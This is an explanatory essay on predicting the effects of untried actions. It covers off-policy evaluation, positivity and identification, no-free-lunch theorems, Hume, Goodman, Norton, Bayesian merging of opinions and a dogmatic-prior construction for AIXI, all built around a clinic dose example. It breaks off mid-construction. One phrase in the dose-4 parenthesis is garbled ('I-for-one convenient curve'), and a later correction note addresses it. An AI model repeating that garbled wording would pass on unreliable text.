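# Inductive bias as the only route to predicting the consequences of actions never tried

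## What records of past actions leave open about an action never taken

Hospitals, lenders and websites keep records of their past actions. A typical record holds a situation, the action someone took, and the outcome. Statisticians call such records logged data, and the rule that chose the actions is the logging policy, whether that rule is a doctor's judgement, a printed guideline or a computer program. People often want to use the records to judge a rule that would have acted differently. Machine-learning researchers call this off-policy evaluation. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) describes it as estimating the value of one policy, meaning the average outcome it produces, from data collected under another.

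Estimating a new rule's results from past records works tolerably well as long as the logging policy sometimes took the actions the rule calls for. If the policy never took an action, nobody has seen what follows it, and any forecast has to rest on an assumption that links it to something observed. A statistician can state that assumption explicitly, for example that outcomes change smoothly with the size of a dose. It can also be implicit in a learned model of how the world responds to actions, or in a large model trained on data from many sources. Researchers disagree about whether training on such varied data avoids the problem or only moves it.

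A logging policy's support is the set of situation-action pairs that it takes with probability above zero. Off-policy researchers express the same idea by requiring overlap between the logging policy and the new one, and epidemiologists by requiring positivity. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines that term as a non-zero probability of the action for every combination of confounding variables that occurs in the population.

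### A clinic that has never given dose 10

Suppose a clinic treats one illness with one drug. It gives each patient dose 1, 2 or 3 at random and records whether the patient recovers. The recovery rate is 40% at dose 1, 50% at dose 2 and 60% at dose 3. The clinic has never given dose 4 or dose 10, and someone now asks what the recovery rate would be at dose 10.

In one possible world, World A, each extra unit of the drug multiplies the odds of recovery by 1.5 at every dose. The odds are 2 to 3 at dose 1, 1 to 1 at dose 2 and 3 to 2 at dose 3, which gives exactly the clinic's three means. At dose 10 the odds are about 26 to 1. In another possible world, World B, recovery follows the same curve up to dose 4, but then the drug becomes toxic and recovery falls in a straight line to 0.05 at dose 10.

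| Dose | Given by the clinic? | Mean recovery, World A | Mean recovery, World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | never | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | never | 0.96 | 0.05 |

To see whether the records could ever favour one world over the other, write down the probability of a single record. Let $x$ be the patient's situation, $d$ the dose and $y$ the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). Let $p(x)$ be how common the situation is, $\pi(d \mid x)$ the probability that the clinic gives dose $d$ in it, and $m_w(d)$ the mean recovery at dose $d$ in world $w$. Then

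$$P_w(x,d,y) = p(x)\,\pi(d \mid x)\,m_w(d)^{y}\,\bigl(1-m_w(d)\bigr)^{1-y}.$$

For doses 1, 2 and 3, $m_w(d)$ is the same in both worlds, so this expression is too. For dose 10, $\pi(10 \mid x)$ is zero, so the expression is zero in both worlds and doesn't depend on $m_w(10)$, the only number that differs between them. Every possible record is therefore equally probable in World A and World B.

Now add a million patients, split evenly over the three doses. The standard error of each mean falls below 0.001, so the clinic knows the top three rows of the table extremely well. The probability of the whole dataset under World A, divided by its probability under World B, is still a product of ones. (That the worlds agree at dose 4 is only because I-for-one convenient curve serves both; a third world with recovery of 0.20 at dose 4 would fit the records just as well.)

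In statistical terms, recovery at dose 3 is identified and recovery at dose 10 is not. A quantity is identified when unlimited data of the kind observed, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The assumptions matter here because, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes, researchers typically cannot test them fully with statistics and have to defend them from theory or other evidence.

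A computer will still produce a number for dose 10. Logistic regression, which assumes that each unit of the drug multiplies the odds by a constant, fits the three means perfectly and gives 0.96. A straight line also fits them perfectly and gives 1.30, an impossible recovery rate. A method that copies the mean from the nearest recorded dose gives 0.60. All three methods use the same records, so the disagreement comes from the methods. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of several hypotheses that fit its data equally well.

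Flexible methods have an inductive bias too, and it sometimes comes from a minor setting. Zivich and colleagues fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to a small table in which everyone in one group had taken the action, and used it to estimate each group's probability of taking the action. When each final branch had to contain at least ten people, the forest's estimates were close to those of a simple logistic model. When the minimum was five, the forest could estimate a probability of one for the group that had all taken the action, and the action's effect then couldn't be estimated because the calculation divided by zero.

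### The general result

The argument also applies beyond drugs. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove a version in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* for language models built from many interchangeable modules, where the "action" is forcing the model to use a particular module. If the logging policy gives an action probability zero in a set of situations that occurs with positive probability, the data do not identify the action's effect there unless an assumption links it to the effects of actions the policy does take. This result requires that the models under consideration allow at least two different effects for the missing action. More samples from the same policy do not help, but a structural assumption does, as does a new intervention that gives the missing action a positive probability.

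If every model under consideration sets recovery at dose 10 to 0.96, that value follows from the choice of models.

The uncertainty that a gap in the records creates depends on how often the new rule chooses actions in that gap. Khan and colleagues split a policy's value into a part from the region with overlap, which the data identify, and a part from the region without. Suppose age has no bearing on recovery, and a new rule gives dose 3 to patients under 80 and dose 10 to the tenth of patients who are 80 or older. The first part is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. The second is a tenth of an unknown number between 0 and 1, so the rule's value lies between 0.54 and 0.64. The records alone cannot narrow that range. This is called partial identification, which means that data and assumptions confine a quantity to a range rather than a single value. Khan and colleagues tighten such ranges by assuming a limit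 on how fast outcomes change.

Records can show which of two policies is better even when they don't determine the value of either. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026), a paper on choosing software tools for AI systems from logs, shows that an unsupported action cancels out of a comparison when both policies choose it in the same situations. For example, suppose two rules both give dose 10 to the over-80s, but one gives younger patients dose 2 and the other gives them dose 3. Nobody knows the value of either rule, but the second beats the first by 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 in World A, World B and any other world that fits the records.

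### Rare is not never

An empty cell in a table can mean that the action was impossible, or only that nobody happened to take it. Zivich and colleagues treat the impossible case as a failure of identification and the accidental one as a failure of estimation, which a larger sample can in principle fix. Their example has 246 people, of whom 15 belong to a group in which everyone took the action. They imagine one population in which people of this kind can never go without the action, and another in which they go without it with probability 0.01. The table is consistent with both populations, and only background knowledge can tell them apart. Zivich and colleagues call the sample from the second population unlucky, but in that population all 15 people would take the action about 86% of the time.

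If, in the clinic example, a dispensing error unrelated to the patient's condition led to dose 10 once in 100,000 treatments, a million patients would include about ten such cases. We would expect nine or ten of these patients to recover in World A and at most one in World B. Those ten records would nearly settle which world the clinic is in, a question on which the other records provide no evidence.

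Wang and colleagues show that with $N$ records, in which the action is taken with probability $\beta$, no estimator can guarantee an average error below a constant times $\min\{1, 1/\sqrt{N\beta}\}$. This bound depends on $N\beta$, the expected number of times the action appears in the records. If $\beta = 0$, that number is zero for every $N$, so collecting more records does not lower the bound.

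Some identified quantities still take too much data to estimate in practice. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs a task of $H$ steps with partly hidden states, in which the logging policy covers the relevant actions well. The number of logged episodes needed to estimate the new policy's value to within 1/8 still grows as $(3/2)^H$, even if the analyst knows that one of two fully specified models is true. At 50 steps that factor is over 600 million. This happens because a reset erases the evidence about the one transition that matters. Enough data would overcome this obstacle, which is not true when the logging policy never takes the action at all, though an analyst with a limited budget may not care about the difference.

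Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, doubt that the probability of a treatment is often exactly zero. They argue that if a treatment makes sense for a patient at all, someone will eventually break the guideline, so the probability is tiny but not zero. That seems right for many hospital records, but the argument applies poorly to software, which can exclude an action outright. Khan and colleagues point out that people have good reason to want such exclusions in high-stakes settings. The argument also doesn't cover drugs invented after the records were made.

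### Hidden confounding is a different obstacle

The clinic chose doses at random. If its doctors had instead given dose 3 mainly to the fittest patients, the 0.60 would partly reflect fitness, and no analyst could correct for this if the records didn't include fitness. This problem is called hidden confounding, and it undermines conclusions about doses that the clinic did give.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) contains a proof that keeps the outcomes of patients who received dose 3 and, for everyone else, replaces the outcome they would have had on dose 3 with an arbitrary value. Nobody observed the replaced outcomes, so the records stay the same, but the average result of giving everyone dose 3 changes. The proof requires only that some patients received something else.

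Randomisation removes confounding, because patients assigned dose 3 by lot are representative of those who are not. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) avoids confounding by construction, since the designer chooses the action probabilities and draws actions from them. But randomising among doses 1, 2 and 3 provides no data on dose 10, and worlds A and B already assume that this randomisation is perfect.

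### Grades of "never tried"

Predicting the effects of some untried actions takes stronger assumptions than predicting others. The case that seems to need the weakest assumptions is a familiar action in an unfamiliar situation. For example, doctors give clot-dissolving drugs to stroke patients, but *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* explains that current guidelines rule them out for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke. A registry of patients treated according to the guidelines would contain plenty of evidence about the drugs but none about their use in late arrivals.

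One way to bridge such a gap is to assume that the difference in effect between two actions is the same in every situation. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) shows how these differences can then be combined. If some patients could receive dose 1 or 2, and others dose 2 or 3, the data identify both differences, and adding them gives the effect of dose 3 relative to dose 1, even for patients who could never receive dose 3. Each dose must have a positive probability in some group of patients who could also receive another of the linked doses, so this method cannot estimate the effect of dose 10 if no patient could receive it.

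A learned model that has seen an action in some situations may still fail to predict its effect in a new one. Wang and colleagues trained small language-model-style networks on four operations over 31 numbers, withholding 16 of the 124 pairs of number and operation. Networks trained directly on the effects of forced operations got every training pair right but only about 0.2% of the withheld pairs, compared with about 3% for random guessing. Networks trained on the full table got everything right, so the withheld pairs were not intrinsically harder. Larger networks and more training did not fix the failure. This is one artificial task, and the networks had no other source of knowledge about arithmetic, but they failed even though the withheld pairs followed the same rules as the training pairs.

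Strictly, the records do not identify the effects of intermediate values or new combinations either, such as dose 2.5, or dose 2 together with a second drug that the clinic has only given alone. Recovery could plunge at 2.5 and climb back by 3, and two drugs that are safe alone can be harmful together. Most people would accept smoothness between doses 2 and 3 more readily than the absence of an interaction, but that is a judgement about pharmacology that the clinic's files do not contain. Ring and Schomaker point out that some such assumption is unavoidable with a continuous treatment, since a finite sample leaves gaps almost everywhere. They count filling a gap between observed values as a special case of extrapolation, that is, predicting outside the support of the data.

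Doses 4 and 10 lie on the same scale as the recorded doses but outside their range. Some researchers decline to make predictions outside the range of their data. *Effects of projected increases in heat exposure on linguistic development*, a study of two-year-olds, considered only temperature shifts that were plausible given its data and left out the extreme increases projected under high emissions.

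Surgery is a new kind of action for a clinic that has only given the drug. It has no position on the dose scale, so assuming that outcomes vary smoothly with dose doesn't help predict its effects. To predict them, the clinic must first describe surgery and the drug in terms that make them comparable, and its choice of description is part of the assumption behind the prediction.

All of this concerns one clinic's records. Another hospital may have given dose 10 for years. The clinic would then need to get those records and decide whether that hospital's patients resemble its own. That still takes an assumption, but a much better-informed one than the clinic could make from its own records. A model trained on many sources may already have learned from the other hospital's results. If nobody has ever given dose 10, there are no results for the clinic or the model to use.

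### Choosing without experimenting

The obvious remedy is to try the action. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns from the logs where they have support and runs live experiments only for the actions that lack it. An agent cannot experiment when a trial would be dangerous, irreversible or forbidden, but it still has to choose an action.

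Suppose the clinic must choose between dose 3 and dose 10 for the next patient, and Worlds A and B are the only candidates. Compared with dose 3, dose 10 gains 0.36 in World A and loses 0.55 in World B. Dose 10 is better on average only if the probability of World A exceeds 0.55/0.91, or about 0.60. The choice depends entirely on that probability, and the clinic's records do not change it, however many there are.

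*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva et al., 2020) compares three responses: forbid the unsupported actions, extrapolate their rewards with a model, or restrict the set of policies considered. It favours the last, partly because it gives explicit control over risk. Other methods score a poorly documented action by a low estimate of its value, which is known as pessimism. Such caution protects the patient in World B. In World A it lowers the chance of recovery by 0.36 for every patient who stays on dose 3, and the clinic could never detect the loss from its records.

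*Correction to the parenthesis on dose 4 above: its first clause should read "That the worlds agree at dose 4 is only because the same curve serves both up to that point".*

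## Does every prediction about an untried action need an inductive bias?

The clinic's records fit a world in which dose 10 cures nearly everyone and a world in which it cures almost nobody. Logistic regression still turned those records into a recovery rate of 0.96. The argument that such a number always reflects an inductive bias has four steps:

1. Several possible worlds fit the data equally well but differ in what the untried action would do.
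2. A definite prediction about the action agrees with some of those worlds and conflicts with others.
3. The data give no reason to prefer the worlds that agree with the prediction, because all the worlds fit the data equally well.
4. So the preference comes from something the learner brought to the data.

### Can logic leave only one world?

Some predictions about an untried action need no inductive bias because they hold in every world. For example, a clinic can predict that the recovery rate at dose 10 lies between 0 and 1, whatever the drug does. The argument is about predictions that hold in only some worlds, and it would fail for those if logic could rule out World A or World B.

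David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*, argued that logic can never do this for a matter of fact, because denying a matter of fact never produces a contradiction. One of his examples is Adam on his first day, with perfect powers of reasoning but no experience. Adam could not infer from water's fluidity and transparency that it would suffocate him. Likewise, someone who had never seen a collision could imagine many outcomes when one billiard ball reaches another, such as both balls stopping or the first bouncing straight back.

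A learner can also narrow the possible worlds to one by ruling out the others in advance, as logistic regression does, but nothing in the clinic's records justifies ruling them out.

### Does a prediction always favour some worlds?

A forecast of "somewhere between 0 and 1" is consistent with every world that fits the records, but the clinic learns nothing from it. Any narrower range rules out at least one of those worlds.

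A program could toss a coin to choose between 0.96 and 0.05. It has no standing preference for either world, so it's hard to call the coin an inductive bias. But something other than the data still picks the answer, and that answer is no better than a guess. The argument is therefore safest as a claim about predictions that someone offers as better than a guess.

### Can the records support a pattern that covers dose 10?

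Most objections to the argument are probably to its third step. The clinic has no records of dose 10, but its records show a pattern that seems to extend to dose 10.

Hume asked what justifies extending a pattern beyond the cases already observed. Past experience, he wrote, gives direct information about "those precise objects only, and that precise period of time". Logic cannot justify the extension, since a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because anyone who argues that patterns will continue because they have before is already assuming that the future will resemble the past.

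Suppose we grant Hume's missing premise that nature is uniform, so the same causes always have the same effects. We can then predict what dose 3 will do tomorrow, but not what dose 10 will do, because World B is as uniform as World A. In both worlds, each dose has a fixed recovery rate. To exclude World B, the clinic has to assume one particular uniformity, a constant multiplier on the odds. Norton (2003) argues more generally in *A Material Theory of Induction* that the world is uniform only in a few special respects, so a principle of uniformity is useless until someone specifies those respects.

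The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard that is to specify. He defined "grue" to mean green if examined before some future time T, and blue otherwise. Every emerald found green so far is therefore also grue. The same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two generalisations conflict about emeralds first examined after T.

The same construction works for actions. Suppose a hospital has tried twenty drugs from one chemical family and found them all harmless, and a doctor now proposes a twenty-first. The first twenty fit both the description "harmless" and the description "harmless if tried before today, harmful otherwise". Since nobody tried the new drug before today, the first description predicts that it is harmless and the second that it is harmful. Trying thirty drugs last year instead of twenty would not have helped, because all thirty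 would fit both descriptions.

The second description looks rigged because it mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before T, green otherwise) would need a date to define "green". Norton discusses the philosopher W. V. Quine's reply that "green" names a natural kind and "grue" does not. Norton answers that there is no universal account of natural kinds, and that in practice scientists find them in the central terms of their current theories. If so, the hospital is right to prefer "harmless", but its reason comes from chemistry and medicine, not from the twenty results.

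World B is harder to dismiss than grue because it involves no dates and many real drugs become toxic above some dose. A learner could reject every description that looks contrived and still be unable to rule out either world.

A more sophisticated way to use the records is to choose the prediction method by cross-validation, in which an analyst fits several methods to part of the data and keeps the one that best predicts the rest. If the clinic sets aside its dose 3 records, logistic regression on the other two doses predicts 0.60 for dose 3, which is exactly right, while copying the nearest recorded dose gives 0.50. Cross-validation therefore selects logistic regression, which predicts 0.96 for dose 10.

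Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this procedure with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method that did worst. Here it keeps the copying method, which predicts 0.60 for dose 10 once the clinic restores all its records. In World A the cross-validated prediction is closer to the truth. In World B, where the true rate is 0.05, the cross-validated prediction is off by 0.91 and the anti-cross-validated one by 0.55. Wolpert concludes that cross-validation needs an assumption about how the candidate methods relate to the problems they will meet. He says it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation. Practically everyone shares the assumption, though according to Wolpert nobody has yet formalised it.

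### What the learner brings

"Something the learner brought" could be a pharmacology textbook, another hospital's results or a software default, and the argument doesn't show that it is arbitrary or wrong. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert put the conclusion in physical terms, saying that anyone who uses a method that generalises from a training set implicitly assumes something about the universe.

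The bias can also be an explicit input to the learning method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, distinguish "data-only" algorithms from "model-dependent" ones, which take a set of hypotheses as input along with the data. They argue that many standard methods are model-dependent, and that theorists can justify such a method by showing that it does well relative to whatever set the user supplies. On this view, logistic regression is a good way of finding the best curve in its family, but the clinic has to defend the assumption that the family contains a curve that is right at dose 10.

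### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems compare all possible learners. For example, if three actions are untried (dose 4, dose 10 and surgery) and each could turn out good or bad, there are eight ways to complete the records. The table shows how many outcomes two predictors get right. The optimist predicts that all three actions are good, and the cautious predictor expects only dose 4 to be good.

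| Dose 4 | Dose 10 | Surgery | Optimist | Cautious predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | 3 | 1 |
| good | good | bad | 2 | 2 |
| good | bad | good | 2 | 2 |
| good | bad | bad | 1 | 3 |
| bad | good | good | 2 | 0 |
| bad | good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| bad | bad | good | 1 | 1 |
| bad | bad | bad | 0 | 2 |
| | | Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other set of three predictions also averages 1.5 correct. Each set gets all three right in one completion, two right in three completions, one right in three completions and none right in one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a similar example, about whether breakfast will be tasty on three successive days, and let the learner see each result before it makes the next prediction. There are 128 such learners, but they all have the same spread of scores.

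Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state the theorem as follows. An unknown function $f$ assigns each input in a finite set $X$ a label from a finite set $Y$. The learner sees the labels of some inputs and guesses the rest, and its loss is the share of those guesses that are wrong. If every function from $X$ to $Y$ is equally probable, then for every learner and every choice of training inputs

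$$\text{expected loss} = \frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}.$$

The proof assumes a uniform distribution over functions, under which the labels of the training inputs carry no information about the other labels. For any unseen input $x$, the probability that $f(x)=y$ is therefore $1/|Y|$ both before and after the data arrive. With two labels this is one half, the same as random guessing.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the result need not hold for every measure of error. Squared error is a simple example. A learner that gives each of the three actions a 50% chance of being good has a squared error of 0.25 per action in every row, while one that commits to yes or no averages 0.5. Hedging therefore beats guessing on this measure, but it gives the learner no idea which of the three actions to avoid.

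### The uniform average is also an assumption

The theorem treats all eight completions as equally probable, and nothing in the records supports that. Lattimore and Hutter object that under such an assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say the uniform distribution can even be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. A critic who uses the theorem to show that all learners are equally good therefore also relies on a bias.

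Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution to compare algorithms and does not claim that it describes the world. He adds that knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose an algorithm, since one also has to know which problems are common.

The four-step argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because it needs only two worlds that fit the data and differ on the action, and it never averages over worlds. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves related results without assigning probabilities to worlds. His learner watches an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each digit before seeing it. In the simplest version, the learner succeeds if from some point on all its guesses are right. Any method then succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, and every method fails on some sequence where another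 succeeds. For instance, reversing every guess produces a method that never succeeds on the same sequence as the original. Unlike the clinic, Belot's learner has the advantage of finding out the right answer after each guess.

### A preference for simple worlds

If some bias is unavoidable, a single one may still suit nearly every problem. Lattimore and Hutter propose a preference for simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces a function's outputs. They show that if simpler functions are more probable, some learner does better than chance on average. They call this result "extremely weak" and also prove a stronger one, in which a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its data makes few errors on simple problems, provided the training data are selected broadly, for example at random.

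Their own example shows what happens otherwise. There are sixteen inputs, the four-digit strings from 0000 to 1111, and the label of each is its first digit. The learner prefers simple rules and sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, all labelled 0. The simplest function that fits them is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If a coin toss had decided whether the learner saw each string, the learner would very likely have found the true rule. In the language of logged data, showing only the strings that begin with 0 is a logging policy with no support on half the actions. The learner's preference for simple rules did not prevent the errors on those actions, even though the true rule was extremely simple.

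Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, provide evidence that a simplicity bias suits a wide range of real problems. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random. They also rearranged tables of data, such as airline delay records, into images, and found that networks designed for computer vision still fitted the correct labels better than random labels. Even language models with random weights assigned higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences.

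This is a good reply to the claim that every problem needs its own tailor-made learner, but a weaker one to the argument about untried actions. Goldblum and colleagues say that the untrained models can guess accurately as long as the true sequences also tend to be simple, which is an assumption about the world. They also distinguish the problems covered by the no-free-lunch theorems from a model's failure on cases unlike its training data, and dose 10 is one such case.

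Simplicity may not even favour World A by much. Describing World B takes a few extra symbols for the drop after dose 4, but in a programming language with a built-in command for toxicity, World B might have the shorter program. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of language can make a fairly large difference to the measured complexity of short strings, so we again face Goodman's problem of which vocabulary to start from.

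### Does the argument prove too much?

Hume asked why anyone should expect the next loaf of bread to be nourishing, given only that earlier loaves were. His doubt applies to actions we have already tried as well as to untried ones. If every prediction needs an inductive bias, including the prediction that dose 3 will keep working, then singling out untried actions seems pointless.

The objection is logically correct, but in practice the clinic can check its predictions about dose 3 on new patients from the same source. If it treats another thousand patients with dose 3, the standard error of the new mean is about 0.016, so the clinic would almost certainly notice if the true rate had fallen from 0.60 to 0.50. It could not detect an error about dose 10 no matter how many new patients it treated under the old policy.

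The usual guarantees of learning theory have the same limit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that theorists normally measure a learner's risk as its probability of error on a new case from the source that produced the training data. The clinic's policy never produces a case with dose 10, so two predictors that agree on every other dose have the same risk, even if one predicts 0.96 for dose 10 and the other predicts 0.05. A sound guarantee of low risk can therefore cover both.

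A follower of Hume could correctly point out that even a thousand successful checks on dose 3 reveal nothing about the next patient. But if later patients do respond differently, the clinic will find out. Hume himself said that he was "quite satisfied" as an agent and wanted to know the foundation of the inference only as a philosopher.

### Known laws as a licence to predict

Engineers can use the law of gravitation to calculate a spacecraft's path on a route that no spacecraft has flown, and it sounds strange to call that law a bias. The most developed version of this objection is Norton's material theory of induction, which holds that facts about a particular domain, rather than any universal rule, justify an inductive inference. Norton compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. He argues that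 the first is secure and the second fragile because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures.

In a limiting case, a licensing fact and the evidence together entail the conclusion. Newton showed that if the sun's pull varies as $1/r^n$ with distance $r$, then the axis of a nearly circular orbit generally rotates, at a rate that determines $n$. Astronomers saw no such rotation, so $n=2$ follows. The clinic's 0.96 follows in the same way from its three means and the assumption of a constant multiplier. Both deductions are valid, but Newton had far better grounds for his premise. Norton grants that such cases still involve risk, which the scientist took on earlier by accepting the premise.

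The inductive step is therefore the claim that the law covers the new case. Norton's rule about elements has exceptions, such as sulfur, which comes in several forms with different melting points. Someone who had handled only one form and applied the rule to another would have made a reasonable inference but got the wrong answer.

Norton also holds that a fact can license an inference even if the scientist doesn't know it. Skeels writes in *A Tale of Two Nortons* that this appeal to facts is meant to end the regress of justification, because facts, unlike beliefs, don't need justifying. That doesn't help the clinic much, because it has to decide without knowing whether it is in World A, where the licensing fact holds, or World B, where it doesn't. It also can't cite the constant multiplier at all doses as evidence, since that would assume what it wants to show.

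The clinic can look for a different fact that bears on the matter, such as the concentration at which the drug damages liver cells in a laboratory dish. I think Norton's theory is most useful here, because it turns a vague worry about extrapolation into a specific claim that people can investigate. But it does not refute the four-step argument, because the laboratory result comes from outside the clinic's records, and applying it to patients requires a further licence. Norton traces such licences to other facts, and those facts to still others, and leaves open where the chain ends.

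### Trying the action, or declining to predict

The claim that inductive bias is the only route applies to prediction. Asking an expert or running a simulation still relies on inductive bias, because the expert's judgement and the simulation's equations contain assumptions. Trying dose 10 avoids inductive bias, but it replaces the prediction with new records, so the third step of the argument no longer applies.

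The clinic can also choose a dose without making a prediction. For example, it can pick the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the largest amount by which the alternative could turn out to be better. Recovery at dose 3 is 0.60, and recovery at dose 10 could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst-case regret is therefore 0.40 for dose 3 and 0.60 for dose 10, so the clinic would stay with dose 3. If recovery at dose 3 were only 0.40, the two regrets would be reversed and the clinic would choose dose 10, even though it would know no more about that dose than before.

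## Why a Bayesian prior about an untried action is never corrected

Even if every prediction about dose 10 needs an inductive bias, the bias might be temporary. A Bayesian learner starts with a bias in the form of a prior, which gives each possible world a probability. After each observation, it multiplies each world's probability by the chance of that observation in that world, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. People who start with very different priors often end up with nearly the same forecasts, so a learner may only need a prior broad enough to include the truth.

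### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem behind this hope in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains it with two observers who hold different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. If neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, both can be certain that their forecasts of the stream's entire future will converge.

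The lecture's example is a coin. A sceptic starts with a 0.11 chance of heads and an optimist with 0.89. After 600 simulated flips, 64% of them heads, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about 0.01. (For a coin with one fixed bias the convergence strictly follows from a different theorem, because both observers gave that exact bias probability zero.)

The theorem concerns the stream that the observers see. Suppose two doctors watch the clinic, one nearly sure of World A and the other of World B, where dose 10 is toxic. Each possible record has the same probability in both worlds, so the doctors' forecasts of the stream are identical from the first day. The theorem's conclusion already holds, yet the doctors still disagree about whether dose 10 is toxic.

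Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves the corresponding result for a learner that acts, where the value of a policy usually gives less weight to later rewards. If the prior gives the true environment a positive probability, the learner's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value. Leike points out that this result, called on-policy value convergence, does not extend to actions the learner doesn't take. If the learner underrates a better policy, it may never follow that policy and so never discover the mistake.

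### Nine to one, for ever

Suppose the clinic gives World B a probability of 0.9 and World A a probability of 0.1. A patient receives dose 3 and recovers. Both worlds gave this a probability of 0.60, so the new probability of World B is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.60}{0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.60} = 0.9.$$

If the patient does not recover, 0.40 replaces 0.60 throughout and the answer is the same. After any number of patients, the odds are

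$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{records})}{P(A \mid \text{records})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times 1 \times 1 \times \cdots \times 1 = 9.$$

Each 1 is a likelihood ratio, the probability of one record in World B divided by its probability in World A. The calculation is the same whether a doctor chose the prior or a computer derived it from other data.

The forecast for dose 10 can still change. If we add a World C, in which the drug does nothing and 40% of patients recover at every dose, and set the prior at 0.50 for C, 0.45 for B and 0.05 for A, the clinic's forecast for dose 10 is 0.27. The records for doses 2 and 3 soon rule out World C, and the forecast falls to 0.14. The clinic has therefore learned something about dose 10 from other doses, which would be impossible under the uniform prior of the no-free-lunch theorems. But the odds of B against A are still nine to one. Evidence can eliminate worlds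 that are wrong about the tried doses, but the remaining worlds keep the relative probabilities the prior gave them.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

The broadest prior in common theoretical use is the one Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. It works very well for passive prediction. Leike shows that if a program of $K$ bits generates an infinite sequence, a learner with this prior makes at most about $1.4K$ errors in total.

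The length of a program depends on the programming language, but by an invariance theorem, switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The weights therefore change by at most a constant factor. In prediction, evidence eventually overwhelms that factor, so even a terrible choice of language does no harm in the long run. For example, if each observation is twice as probable under the true hypothesis as under its rival, ten observations cancel a factor of 1,024. Leike warns, however, that the constant can be too large for any guarantee about a finite period.

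Suppose the programs for Worlds A and B are equally long in one language, so the two worlds have equal weight and the forecast for dose 10 is 0.505. Suppose also that World B's program is ten bits shorter in the language with a built-in command for toxicity. In that language, World B is 1,024 times as probable as World A, and the forecast is 0.051. Because dose 10 is never tried, no number of patients on the recorded doses will reduce that factor.

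### The dogmatic prior

So far the learner has only watched. A clinic that chooses its own doses could test dose 10, and the test can be worthwhile even at nine-to-one odds against the drug. The expected recovery rate at dose 10 is 0.14, so testing it on one patient means 0.46 fewer expected recoveries than giving dose 3. But there is a one-in-ten chance of gaining 0.36 expected recoveries for every later patient. If a single test settled the question, the expected gain would exceed the loss with 13 or more later patients.

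Even a Bayesian agent with a broad prior and a long future may not always run such tests. The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward, taking into account what it might learn. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers have treated it as a theoretical ideal of intelligence.

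Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the hope fails for some universal priors. Rewards and the value $V$ of a policy both lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any small positive number $\varepsilon$, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$.

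1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, the average of all computable environments weighted by a universal prior.
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ exactly while the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives reward 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this "going to hell".
3. Form the new mixture $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. It is still universal, because every environment keeps some positive weight. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.
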